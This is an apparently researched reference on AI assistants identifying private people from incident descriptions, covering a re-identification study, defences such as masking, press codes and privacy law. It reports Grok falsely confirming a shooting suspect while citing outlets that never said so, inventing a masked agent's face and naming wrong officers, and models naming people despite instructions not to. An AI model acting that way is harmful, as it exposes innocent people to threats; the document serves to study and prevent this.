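Since the real interviews have no answer key, Wen and Li built a set of fictional interviews based on people whose names they knew. They began with 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and who had linked to web pages about themselves. For each person, a model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview with eight questions about using AI at work. Reviewers checked the text and removed direct identifiers. About half of the collected facts ended up in the interviews, either stated or implied. When 30 human judges tried to tell these interviews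 from real ones, they were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li then told nine models to identify the interviewees. They tested 15 configurations, with web search on or off and, for some models, different amounts of reasoning before answering. Models with search could run up to ten searches per interview, and Wen and Li blocked results from the Reddit forum.

The five best configurations found between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the people. Two of them use open-weight models (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash), which anyone can download and run without the safeguards of a provider's service. Average search times among the five ranged from 41 to 258 seconds, and longer searches did not produce better results.

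The scoring behind these percentages is lenient in two ways. An answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, and models often offered several names. The scoring also accepts any name that scores at least 0.80 on a standard measure of similarity, so "John Stone", which scores 0.88 against "John Smith", would count as a match. Such coincidences are probably rare among candidates whose job and projects fit the interview, but they can only raise the percentages.

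**The main difficulty is finding the right page.** Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified them in 91.2 per cent of cases. But even the best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, got the name into its results for only 53.3 per cent of the people. Its overall accuracy was 48.1 per cent, so it failed mostly because it didn't find the right page. When a model had the right name in its results but did not give it as the answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6 per cent of the time.

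**Models can recall some names from training.** Without any search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified 2.8 per cent. Wen and Li found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash began about half of their successful searches by guessing the person's name before it had appeared in any result, then confirming it. The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting more often learned the name from the pages they found.

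Many of the 822 people are ones a model could plausibly know about, including 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers, 101 founders or chief executives and 45 actors. But a public profession did not always make someone easy to identify. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51 per cent of the professors and 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's field, university and publications are public and together fit one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

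**The models' stated confidence is a good guide to which names are correct.** Across the six strongest search configurations, 18 to 45 per cent of all names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those the models labelled "high" or "very high" confidence. Keeping only the confident names therefore removes most of the wrong ones without any checking, but leaves fewer names. Kimi K3 gave a confident name for 39 per cent of the interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting did so for 36 per cent.

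A developer can use the same labels to hold back weak guesses, but needs to test them on the model in question. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 97 per cent of the names labelled "very high" were right, but only 44 per cent of those labelled "high" were. Without search, the precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" names fell from 99 to 55 per cent, and the model gave confident labels to a larger share of its names.

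### Masking the text and instructing the model

Wen and Li tested six defences on 143 of the 822 interviews. At least one of 12 configurations had already identified the person in each of the 143, so the percentages below are not rates for all the interviews.

| What Wen and Li did | Mean accuracy of the 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% |
| Masked named entities | 62.0% |
| Masked named entities, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
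| Paraphrased passages that a trained model had marked as identifying | 48.4% |
| Removed those passages | 35.1% |
| Replaced true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Told the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Many researchers rely on named-entity masking before they release data. It automatically removes names, places, organisations and similar items from a text. Masking did little to prevent identification here, since at least one of the 12 configurations still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Someone's role, a project and the years they spent on it can together fit only one person, even when the description contains nothing the software recognises as a name.

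*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* reports a similar weakness in real interviews. Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of Anthropic's transcripts whose interviewees they had identified or narrowed down to a few people. After masking, three attacking models still succeeded on 26 to 40 of them. The researchers' own method rewrites identifying details of any kind in vaguer terms. Its best versions reduced the number to between 0 and 7 and kept about three quarters of the information an analyst might want.

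Masking would affect an incident request differently. In "Who was the cyclist hit on Main Street last Tuesday?" the software would remove the street and the day, and the request could then refer to any cyclist hit anywhere. Nobody could identify the cyclist from what was left, but a user who only wanted to know what had happened couldn't find the news story either. Other incident requests contain nothing to mask. For example, "The surgeon who operated on the wrong twin" has no name, place or date but may still fit only one person.

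False details halved the mean accuracy, but several models detected contradictions between the details, treated them as transcription errors and kept their candidate. This is equivalent to loosening a search condition, and it works here only because an interview contains dozens of other details.

The instruction not to identify anyone reduced accuracy the most, but its effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting named nobody in any of the 143 interviews, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139. The accuracy of Gemini 3.7 Flash fell only from 97 to 50 per cent. Across all 12 configurations, 727 of the 1,716 answers named someone despite the instruction. Overall accuracy was 21.6 per cent, or about 370 correct answers, so nearly half of the 727 contained only wrong names. Weaker models gave many of these wrong answers. GPT-4.1 Mini, in a configuration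 that could not search, named someone in 122 answers and was right in about nine.

The other 989 answers withheld the name, but in 58 per cent of them the model still described the person's occupation, employer, field or other distinguishing details. In one, the model replaced the name with a notice that the name was being withheld, then mentioned a research fellow in biochemical engineering, two named institutions and an unusual type of lectureship. A reader could find the person by searching for that description.

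Retrieval exposure was also common. The name had already appeared in the model's search results for 37 per cent of the answers that withheld it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never named the right person under the instruction, yet it retrieved the right name for 62 per cent of the interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting retrieved it for 18 per cent, and its answers were nearly always empty. An evaluator who read only the final answers would give both models an accuracy of zero. But if the developer stores search results or shows them to the user, the Gemini model has exposed many more people than GPT-5.6 Terra.

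### What carries over to incident requests

The interviewees in AgentDoxx say about 800 words each, whereas the request about the cyclist is one short sentence. An agent that finds a possible match for an interview can check it against many other details, which is probably one reason the confident names were so often right. The cyclist request gives only three details, so there is little left to check once the agent has used them to search. A model may then be confident about a person who fits the description but has no other connection to the incident, and none of these experiments measures how often that happens.

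In another respect, the cyclist is easier to find than an interviewee, because the request and the newspaper story describe the same event, just as the two Netflix ratings came from the record that the model had to find. A person's interview and web page describe them differently, so the agent has to work out that both are about the same person. In AgentDoxx, the difficulty was getting a page with the name into the search results. If the local paper named the cyclist, the first search for the collision may return her name.

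The newspaper stories in Sweeney's hospital study named 77 per cent of the people they mentioned, and the AgentDoxx models chose correctly in 91 per cent of cases once the name was in their results. Multiplying these rates suggests that an agent that always found the right story would name about 70 per cent of the people. This is a rough guess, because it combines American newspapers from 2011 with fictional interviews from 2026. It may be too high, because the agent can still mix up the people named in a report.

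If no report named the cyclist, the agent has to combine details as it does with an interview, and the results above probably overstate its chance of identifying her. The people in these studies were mostly easy to find online. The AgentDoxx participants had published their own names and links, the scientists who could be matched had published research, and 33 of the 43 Swiss participants appeared by name on a company website. A private individual without this kind of online presence is more like the 16 participants whom Thees and colleagues couldn't identify by hand.

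Memory matters less for recent incidents, because they happened after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized a widely reported incident from several years ago, including names that newspapers have since removed. For those older incidents, switching off web search would not reliably keep a name out of the answer.

We have the least evidence about incidents that left no public trace. The web-search tests were designed so that most of the people in them could be found, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent gives a name when it should give none. Thees and colleagues did include 16 people whose incidents left no public trace, and their agent gave a wrong name or household for two of them. That agent had fixed stopping points and was built for one task in one country, so a general assistant may do worse.

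## When the wrong person is named

The wrong names in these experiments went no further than the researchers. After real incidents, people have received threats and left their homes because strangers wrongly linked them to what happened. In the first of the four cases below, people made the mistake without a chatbot. In the other three, Grok either repeated a false name or generated a false face.

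Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Journalists and fact-checkers can read its mistakes there, but they can't see wrong answers given in private chats. The reported cases therefore can't show how often any assistant misidentifies people, or whether Grok does so more often than others.

### A wrong date in a police appeal

In June 2020, a video showed a cyclist accosting three young people on a trail in Bethesda, Maryland, as they put up flyers about the killing of George Floyd. The video drew more than 30 million views. The man wore a helmet and sunglasses, according to Institutional Investor, so viewers could see little of his face.

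The police's first appeal for public help gave the wrong date, according to the BBC's *Internet sleuths name wrong man in police appeal*. People searched Strava, an app where cyclists publish their rides, and found a marketing executive who had used the trail on that date. He was working at home on the correct date.

The ride log was accurate, but it led to the wrong man because the police had given the wrong date, which the searchers had no reason to doubt. An ambiguous date such as "last Tuesday" can lead to the wrong collision in the same way. Even with the right date, the log would have shown only that he was one of the people on the trail that day.

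Strangers accused the executive of racism and of hurting a child. Others published his home address, and police had to patrol the area. People also wrongly accused a retired police officer, and The Spokesman-Review's *Internet vigilantes falsely link ex-officer to teens' attack* describes strangers emailing his wife and calling his 74-year-old mother. The address people published as his was wrong too, according to DCist, a local news site. A Washington, D.C., council member shared one of the two names on Instagram and later deleted the post.

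The encounter took place on a Monday, the accusations reached the retired officer on Thursday, and the police charged someone else on Friday. Maryland's attorney general said publicly that the executive was not a suspect, and dozens of people apologised to him. The correction could come this quickly because the police had found the right man. Somebody wrongly accused over an unsolved incident may wait much longer to be cleared.

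### A lookalike and a fake news account

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on Wednesday 10 September 2025, and the authorities did not name the suspect until Friday. During those two days, the public could not find out who shot him, but thousands of posts named a 77-year-old retired banker as the shooter. He was in Toronto at the time.

*Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk's shooter on social media* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025) explains that the man, a banker, looked like someone the police had briefly detained. The detained man was not the gunman either, so even a perfect match between the two faces would have led to an innocent person. A fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal lists both men among the people misidentified in posts.

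The claim seems to have started with an X account that posed as a Fox television station in Nevada to draw readers to its ad-supported website. Other users repeated the claim and cited "Fox" as their source. One post naming the banker as the gunman received nearly three million views.

Some users then asked Grok whether the claim was true. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes Grok's reply that the banker was the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of those outlets had reported it. In other replies Grok called the claim unconfirmed or discredited, so users asking about the same man could get opposite answers. CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the authorities released his name. Grok later described the banker as "falsely accused", according to Reuters' *Rumors, misinformation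 about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025), but his name and face had already spread widely on X.

The banker received abusive messages, told the local police and tried to remove himself from all social media. This was a loss, because he is an advocate for patients with a rare form of arthritis and used social media to reach them.

These users already had a name and wanted to check it. A developer who looks only for requests that ask for a name would miss these users, but wrongly confirming a name does at least as much damage as supplying a wrong one. The confirmation may even persuade more people than the original rumour. S. Shyam Sundar, a professor at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to consider AI more reliable than a stranger online.

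### An invented face and a shared name

On 7 January 2026, a U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in bystanders' videos, so X users uploaded frames and asked Grok to remove the mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that Grok complied and filled in the hidden part of his face.

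A frame of a masked man doesn't contain the information needed to draw his mouth and chin. An AI model that enhances the image fills in a plausible face, which can look sharp even if it is wrong. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), writing that an enhanced image can be clear and still be "devoid of reality" as a means of identifying someone.

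A name soon circulated with the image, and its origin remains unclear. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reproduces a Facebook post containing both, along with the local prosecutor's contact details and instructions to demand the man's prosecution.

At least two uninvolved men with that name came under attack. One owns a gun shop in Missouri and has never been to Minnesota. He resembles the generated face, which may have convinced people they had the right man, though he told a local newspaper that he has 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, whose newsroom was covering the shooting.

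Many people can share a name, and a search for it returns whoever has the most prominent pages, such as a shopkeeper with a business page or a newspaper publisher. Someone who asks an assistant about a rumoured name is therefore likely to find a real person's workplace and photograph, which make the rumour look better founded than it is.

By the next day, several news organisations had named a different man as the agent. Government officials had said that a car dragged the agent in June, and a court filing about such an incident named the officer. This is much stronger evidence than a likeness because it connects a name to a documented event in the agent's past.

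Image enhancement had already caused trouble in Utah. When users asked Grok to improve the FBI's photographs of the suspect, it produced a different person and distorted the design on the suspect's shirt, according to PolitiFact. A sheriff's office there shared one of the altered pictures. One enhanced image made the 22-year-old suspect look much older, so anyone who compared faces with it might have ruled him out and settled on an older man.

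### An old photograph of two police officers

In June 2026 the police in Hampshire, England, released footage from December 2025 of officers arresting an 18-year-old student. A man had stabbed the student and then told the police that he himself was the victim of a racist attack. The officers handcuffed the student as he was telling them he had been stabbed, and he died soon afterwards. The force did not name the officers.

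Social media users named a woman and a man who had nothing to do with the arrest. Their evidence was a 2020 photograph that accompanied a press release about a bravery award, the Polish radio station RMF24 reports. The photograph was genuine and showed two Hampshire officers, but the woman had left the force in April 2024, about twenty months before the arrest. One post accusing them passed a million views. Grok also wrongly identified them to users as the two officers in the footage.

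In Full Fact's *'It escalated to a quite horrendous point'*, the woman says she saw one or two unpleasant comments at first and wasn't much bothered. Four or five hours later there were thousands of people, some of whom wrote that she shouldn't be alive, and a search for her name brought up claims that she was a murderer. The police temporarily moved her to a safe place. The Home Secretary said the wrongly accused man also had to move to protect his family, according to V2 Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok* (2026).

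The local police staff association confirmed that neither of them had been involved, and Grok acknowledged its error. The woman's old LinkedIn posts mentioned that she had left the police, so an assistant with web search might have found the contradiction before it answered.

To find it, the assistant would have had to read about her career. Checking a name more thoroughly means collecting more information about someone who may well be uninvolved. An assistant that declines to confirm the name avoids both the error and the extra search.

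### Where the false links come from

The causes differ, and so do the checks that would catch them.

| Cause | Where it happened | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Maryland | Does a later notice correct the date? |
| Old photograph | Hampshire | When was it taken, and what was it for? |
| Resemblance | Utah | Does anything besides the face connect the two? |
| Invented facial detail | Minneapolis, Utah | What does the original image show? |
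| Shared name | Minneapolis | Does the source say which bearer of the name it means? |
| Rumour presented as reporting | Utah | Did the outlet publish the story? |

Another cause is mixing up the people in a report, which can happen even when every source is accurate. On the evening after the Utah shooting, CBS News searched for the last man to ask Kirk a question before he died. Reports of the shooting named him because he was there, but Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, described him as the person the FBI was looking for. The error had disappeared by the next morning.

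A model can also produce an accusation when no incident occurred. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* covers a complaint about one such answer. Naming the wrong person from an event description is a different failure, because the searcher starts with a real event.

Sometimes the false identification comes directly from a source. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a man wrestled a weapon from one of them. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traces a false name for him to an article on a website set up on the day of the attack. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es point out that most of the site's sections didn't work and that all its articles dated from that day or the next. According to Information Age, Grok repeatedly credited the nonexistent man. It later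 named the shopkeeper who had actually taken the weapon. Misnaming a hero is less dangerous than misnaming a killer, but the error took credit from someone who had risked his life.

Even an authoritative source can name the wrong person. *A 15-year-old went to a parade in Brooklyn* (Offenhartz, 2025) describes a boy whom the New York police wrongly accused of a mass shooting. He received death threats, and his family went into hiding. An assistant that named him and cited the police would have reported its source correctly but still spread a false accusation against a child.

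### What abstaining does to precision

We can't calculate an error rate from these cases because none of them records how many requests an assistant handled correctly. The following numbers are invented to show how errors add up. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests like the one about the cyclist. The right person appears in its search results for 400 of them, and the other 600 have no findable answer.

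| Invented example | Requests | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person in the results | 400 | 360 | 32 | 8 |
| No findable answer | 600 | 0 | 120 | 480 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 152 | 488 |

The assistant names 512 people, 152 of them incorrectly, so its precision is 360/512, or 70 per cent. Its recall is 36 per cent. In the first row, it gives a wrong name in 32 of the 40 cases where it fails to give the right one, which is close to what Wen and Li observed in AgentDoxx.

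Nearly four fifths of the wrong names come from requests with no findable answer, so the assistant would gain more precision by giving no name in those cases than by choosing better among its results. If it always chose the right person from its results, it would name 400 people correctly, but the 120 other errors would remain and precision would rise only to 77 per cent. If it instead gave no name whenever there was no answer to find, precision would reach 92 per cent, even with all 32 mistakes in the first row.

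The assistant can't tell which row a request belongs to, but it can check whether a page it has read states that this person had this role in this incident. Suppose it gives a name only when a page states this, and that pages do so for 330 of the 360 right names, 8 of the 32 wrong names in the first row and 12 of the 120 wrong names in the second.

| Invented example | Right name | Wrong name | Precision | Recall |
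|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names its best guess | 360 | 152 | 70% | 36% |
| Names only if a page states the link | 330 | 20 | 94% | 33% |
| Same rule, but a false name is circulating | 330 | 98 | 77% | 33% |

The rule prevents 132 wrong names but also blocks 30 correct ones. That loss is smaller than it looks, because the assistant had worked out those 30 names by combining details, and withholding them preserves those people's practical obscurity.

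The last row of the table represents the first hours after a widely discussed incident, when the false link appears in a rumour or mistaken report in 90 of the 120 cases instead of 12. The rule lets 98 wrong names through, and precision falls back to 77 per cent. Utah, Sydney and Brooklyn were situations of this kind.

Asking for a second source would have added little in Utah, where the posts that cited "Fox" probably all went back to one fake account. Repeating the search exposed unstable answers in Wen and Li's tests. It would not help much here either, because a rumour that dominates the results is likely to come up every time. Waiting may help more, since the Maryland police charged the right man within a day of the accusations and the authorities in Utah named a suspect within two days. But a minor collision rarely gets that kind of attention, and if the local paper prints the wrong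 name, a correction may never appear.

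## Recognising the request and judging who could be harmed

It is easiest to avoid naming the wrong person, or exposing the right one, before the search begins, when the assistant has only the user's words. The assistant, or the designer who sets its rules, has to decide whether those words refer to a particular real person, and then who that person is and what could happen to them. The wording is usually enough to tell whether the request is about a particular person, but it contains much less information about who they are. For example, the question "Who was the cyclist hit on Main Street last Tuesday?" doesn't indicate whether the cyclist is an adult or a child, or whether they survived.

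### Does the request point to a particular person?

The question "Was a cyclist hit on Main Street?" is about whether something happened. A complete answer might be that a driver hit a cyclist there on Tuesday evening and an ambulance took her to hospital. A complete answer to "Who was she?" requires a name, and an answer to "Where does she live?" requires a fact unrelated to the collision.

The clearest signal that a request is about a particular person is a change from "a cyclist" to "the cyclist" or "she". Philosophers call a phrase such as "the cyclist hit on Main Street" a definite description, because the speaker assumes that exactly one person fits it. Other signals are a role in an incident, a place, a time, and a request for something that belongs to one person, such as a name, a profile or an address. All of these also appear in harmless requests, and some requests that would identify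 someone contain hardly any of them.

| Request | What a complete answer contains | Does it identify a private individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Was a cyclist hit on Main Street? | Whether it happened, and when | No |
| Is the cyclist or the driver usually liable? | A general rule | No |
| Who was the cyclist who won on Saturday? | A competitor's name | Not usually |
| Who was the cyclist hit on Saturday? | A name | Yes |
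| Find the fundraiser for Saturday's crash | A page that probably names her | Yes |
| Was it the woman who runs the bakery? | Yes or no | Yes |

Software that counted signals would treat the race winner and the injured woman alike, although the winner competed in public and the injured woman did nothing to attract attention. In the bakery question, the user supplies the candidate, as people did when they asked Grok about the Canadian banker, and answering "yes" would link that woman to the crash. A better test is to imagine the complete answer and ask whether a stranger could use it to find one private individual.

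Many privacy filters look for strings such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. The request about the cyclist contains none, and Wen and Li's masking results show how much identifying information can remain after software removes such strings. If the filter checks the answer instead, it may find the names of the mayor, a police spokesman, the reporter and the cyclist in a report of the collision, but a name detector can't determine which of the four needs protection. It would also miss "a 34-year-old who works at the hospital and lives in the north of the town", which contains no name. A language model that reads the whole request can do better, but its designer needs to test it on requests without names, since Ko and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 was more cautious when a user specified the person.

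### How a harmless question turns into identification

A user can identify the cyclist without asking for her name. Suppose someone asks whether there was a collision, then how old the cyclist was, which part of town she lives in and where she works. Any newspaper reader might ask these questions, and the answers are all in the local paper. In the earlier example, these details together cut the candidates from 60,000 people to about two. A fifth question, about the hospital's staff page, could produce a name. An assistant that judges each message separately may find nothing wrong with any of the five.

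The assistant may also have the name before the user asks for it. If its first search returns a story that names the woman, it can answer "Who was she?" two messages later without searching again, so a rule that only restricts searches will not cover that question.

British editors call this mosaic effect jigsaw identification. *The Editors' Codebook* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026) illustrates it with incest cases. One newspaper might name the defendant but leave out his relationship to the child, while another describes the offence as incest but leaves out his name. Anyone who reads both reports can identify the child, even though neither report does so alone. The British code therefore requires every newspaper to name the adult and omit anything that implies the relationship.

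A designer could also borrow a test from the committee's handbook. The test is whether readers could find a celebrity's house from what a newspaper printed, even if it left out the exact location. For the cyclist, the designer would ask whether the user could find her from everything the assistant has told them so far. The test can't cover what the user learned in another conversation or from another assistant.

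### How newsrooms decide whom to name

Editors make these decisions every day, and their codes give reasons that a designer can reuse. British newspapers and magazines that join the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator, agree by contract to follow the Editors' Code. The German Press Council's *German Press Code* (2017) is stricter about names. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) is a legally unenforceable guide. The society is revising it with AI and other changes in mind, according to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). Its ethics committee aims to present recommendations by the end of 2026, according to Phoenix SPJ's *SPJ to review its nearly 100-year-old Code of Ethics* (2025).

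**Accident victims.** The German Press Council holds that readers generally don't need a victim's identity to understand an accident. A newspaper may name an injured private individual only if she, her relatives or someone else with authority consents. Without the name, a curious user can still learn nearly everything they might want to know about a collision, such as where it happened, whether the junction is dangerous and whether the police arrested the driver.

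**The recently dead.** IPSO regards the fact of a death as public, so a British newspaper may report it against the family's wishes, but not before the immediate family know. After a terrorist attack in Tunisia, a local paper waited several hours and then reported a woman's death, relying on confidential sources who said the family had been informed. The family were still waiting for official confirmation, and IPSO found that the paper had broken the code. An assistant is worse placed than that newspaper because it can't ask what the family know, and a user asking who died in a crash may even be a relative who hasn't heard. Under the German code, relatives would normally also have to consent to the name being published.

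**Children.** German newspapers generally may not identify anyone under 18 in reports of crimes and accidents. The British code requires an exceptional public interest to override the interests of a child under 16. In an IPSO case similar to the cyclist's, a newspaper published a photograph of a girl lying on the pavement after a car had apparently hit her outside a school. The paper had blurred her face, but it didn't know that the girl next to her was her sister, and it hadn't established whether their parents knew about the accident. IPSO upheld the mother's complaint, partly because the picture could have broken the news to friends and relatives.

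American broadcasters leave more to judgement. *Identifying Juveniles*, guidance from RTDNA, an association of broadcast and digital journalists, warns that a strict ban on identifying juveniles can prevent the public from understanding important issues. It asks journalists to consider who benefits from identifying the child, why the public needs to know the child's identity and, if the child is a suspect, how strong the evidence is.

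The British Editors' Code offers no public-interest defence for identifying victims of sexual offences. *Victims of sexual assault*, by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, describes a report that gave a child's age when the offences began, the months and years when they took place, and a day of the week connected with how the child had met the defendant. IPSO ruled that people in the child's community would know these details and that the details were likely to help identify the child. IPSO also upheld a complaint against a Scottish newspaper from a man who had accused someone of sexual assault, although the newspaper was legally free to name him. IPSO's *Sexual offences guidance* explains that protection starts with the allegation, even if someone other than the victim makes it, and lasts for life.

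The same British rule also covers disclosure without publication, so press codes are relevant here even though an assistant replies to one user and publishes nothing. In 2019 the Editors' Code of Practice Committee extended the rule to newsgathering after a journalist seeking interviews accidentally disclosed victims' identities to the people he or she approached. This caused concern even though no story had appeared.

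**Suspects.** The Society of Professional Journalists asks reporters to consider the implications of identifying suspects who have not yet been charged. Under the German code, the decision depends on the seriousness of the crime, the strength of the suspicion, the stage of the proceedings and how well known the suspect already is. Publicity carries most weight when the case is very serious or the alleged act conflicts with the suspect's public office. A driver whom the police have only questioned about a collision meets neither condition.

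**Witnesses, bystanders and relatives.** German newspapers generally may not name witnesses, or relatives who have nothing to do with the subject of the report. British editors may identify an accused person's friends and relatives without consent only if they are genuinely relevant or if identifying them is in the public interest. The Times broke this rule when it printed an old photograph of a murder suspect with his arm around a woman and called her "a friend". She had been his colleague years earlier and had not been in contact with him since. The caption did not name her, but people who knew her could recognise her. A chef who appeared in a television still with an alleged serial killer lost his complaint because the article referred to him only as a chef and suggested no personal tie.

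**Officials acting in office.** The German code generally lets newspapers identify judges, prosecutors and others involved in the administration of justice when they are doing their jobs. Few people would object on privacy grounds to someone asking which judge sentenced the driver. The judgement is harder when the authorities haven't released a police officer's name. Asking who he is may be reasonable, but the cases of the wrongly accused couple in Hampshire and the gun-shop owner in Missouri show the harm people can do by answering from rumours.

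When someone belongs to several of these groups, like a 16-year-old driver whom the police suspect of causing the crash, the strictest protection should apply. The assistant often learns someone's age, or that they have died, only by reading the story, so it should not assume that a "cyclist" is an adult who survived.

### Who might be asking

The request about the cyclist could come from her mother, the other driver, a passer-by who called the ambulance, an insurer, a reporter, or someone who blames her for the driver's arrest.

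Most of them could get what they need without an assistant. The mother can ask the hospital or the police, who can check that she is a relative. The driver can go through his insurer, which has a claims file and can ask for the police report. The passer-by may be able to get the police to pass on her flowers. The reporter can call the police press office and answers to an editor. These options are slower than an assistant, but they all involve someone who can ask who wants the information and why. A harasser would struggle to use any of them, so an assistant that names the cyclist helps the harasser more than it helps the others.

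There are exceptions, such as a reporter whose questions the police won't answer because one of their own officers was driving, or a relative abroad who can't get through to the hospital. Refusing to help these people does real harm, but much of the help they need, such as finding the officer's name or the right telephone number, doesn't involve identifying the cyclist.

An assistant can learn a little about an asker's purpose from the conversation. Open hostility is a good reason to refuse, but friendliness is almost no reason to comply. Suppose, as an invented example, that one asker in 100 intends harm. A fifth of these people sound hostile, and so does one in 200 of the others, perhaps because they are upset. Among 1,000 askers, two who intend harm and about five who don't will sound hostile. If the assistant refuses all seven, eight of the remaining 993 still intend harm, so a polite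 message lowers the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

Stated reasons are just as weak, because anyone can type "I'm her sister". A mismatch between the reason and the request is more informative. Someone who wants to send flowers doesn't need to know when the cyclist's shift ends, and a claims handler doesn't need her children's names. An assistant can notice such a mismatch without deciding whether the user is honest. An insurer that provides an assistant to its staff knows much more, since it can see who has logged in and which claim they are handling. When users are anonymous members of the public, the designer is in effect choosing one answer for everyone who sends the same message.

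### Is published information free to repeat?

The usual argument for answering is that a name in the newspaper is already public. A user who is refused can find the story by putting the same words into a search engine. Newspapers print names for people to read, and readers use them to offer help, check the reporting and follow a case through the courts. Refusals can also obstruct accountability. Someone who wants to know which official ignored warnings about the junction may have no lawyer or newsroom to help, and an assistant that withholds every name protects that official.

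Press regulators accept part of this argument. IPSO must consider how far material is already in the public domain, and the code recognises a public interest in freedom of expression itself. In one case, a man complained after the Mirror's website published graphic pictures of his infected spider bite, taken from Facebook. He said only his 30 friends could see the post, although they could share it. IPSO agreed that the images showed a medical condition he was entitled to regard as private, but rejected the complaint because he had urged people to read the post and they had shared it widely.

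However, the argument covers only what someone has published. If the local paper printed the cyclist's age, neighbourhood and employer but not her name, nobody has published that this particular woman was hit. An assistant that identifies her is the one that connects her to the event and removes her practical obscurity, so the comparison with a search engine no longer holds.

It also matters who published the information and for whom. IPSO tells journalists to ask who posted the material, how many people could see it, how those viewers knew the poster and whether the poster expected it to travel further. These questions are close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. The man with the spider bite wanted readers. The cyclist's brother may have named her in a fundraiser so that people would help her, which is different from giving her name to a stranger with a grudge, though only in degree,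 because the page was public. She may have had no say in being named.

The case for repeating a name can weaken with time. Under the German code, later reports of a crime should usually leave out the offender's name, and the interest in rehabilitation grows as the years pass. In a British case, a newspaper published 30 police pictures of people wanted after trouble at a football match, one of whom turned out to be 13. IPSO found an exceptional public interest in publishing his picture. But the police asked the paper to blur each face online once they had identified the person, because the appeal was no longer needed. Someone who finds an old copy of the page can still see the boy's face, even though the reason for showing it has passed.

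Since 2021, the news agency AP has left suspects' names out of brief stories about minor crimes that it doesn't expect to cover beyond the arrest. In *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories*, AP explains that these names are generally not newsworthy outside the local community. AP also refuses to link to other outlets' stories that give the name, so it doesn't treat publication elsewhere as enough reason to identify someone. In its report on the change, carried by The Independent, AP says that being named can make it hard to get a job years later. AP still names suspects in serious cases such as murder.

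Finally, a name makes it easy to find other details, such as a home address. The German Press Council gives private addresses special protection, whereas IPSO holds that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in theirs, unless publication would be intrusive. In one British case, a woman agreed to a newspaper photograph in her street and later reported attempted break-ins. IPSO found no breach, since she had consented and the paper hadn't shown her house number. Whether or not the photograph led to these attempts, a publisher can follow the code and still worry the person concerned.

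The "already public" argument is therefore strongest when a current, reliable report names the person in connection with the incident, especially if that person is an official or has been convicted of a serious crime. It is weaker for an accident victim, whom a British paper may name without her consent but a German one usually may not. It doesn't justify working out a name that no source has linked to the incident, reviving one that a newspaper has withdrawn, or adding an address. The Society of Professional Journalists similarly distinguishes legal access to information from an ethical justification for publishing it.

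### Levels of concern

The table is this reference's own synthesis of the codes, cases and arguments above, and no press body or provider has endorsed it. "Named" means a reliable source says this person had this role in the incident and has not withdrawn the name. A request to confirm a suggested name counts as a request for the name. If more than one row applies, the highest level of concern should apply, except for a current missing-person appeal, which is meant to publicise the name.

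| Person's role | Already named? | What the user asks for | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Either | What happened, without identifying details | Low |
| Missing person | Yes, in a current official appeal | Name and details in the appeal | Low |
| Official acting in office | Yes | Name and official conduct | Low |
| Official acting in office | No | Name | High, mainly because it may be wrong |
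| Adult charged with or convicted of a serious crime | Yes | Name | Low at first, rising with time |
| Adult suspected but not charged, or accused of a minor offence | Either | Name | High |
| Adult victim, witness, bystander or relative | Yes | Name | Moderate, rising with time |
| Adult victim, witness, bystander or relative | No | Name, or details that together identify them | High |
| Child | Either | Name, or details that together identify them | Very high |
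| Victim of a sexual offence | Either | Name, or details that together identify them | Very high |
| Any private individual | Either | Home address, daily movements or family members | Very high |

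## What the law says about naming people from incidents

Press codes bind only the publications that accept them, but legislation can also bind the person who asks for the cyclist's name, anyone who posts it, and the company that runs the assistant. Their duties differ. European law protects people much more than American law does from others repeating their names, even when the name is accurate and already published.

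### When an event description is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Under Recital 26 in the regulation's preamble, someone is identifiable if the holder of the information or another person has "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The test takes account of cost, time and the technology available.

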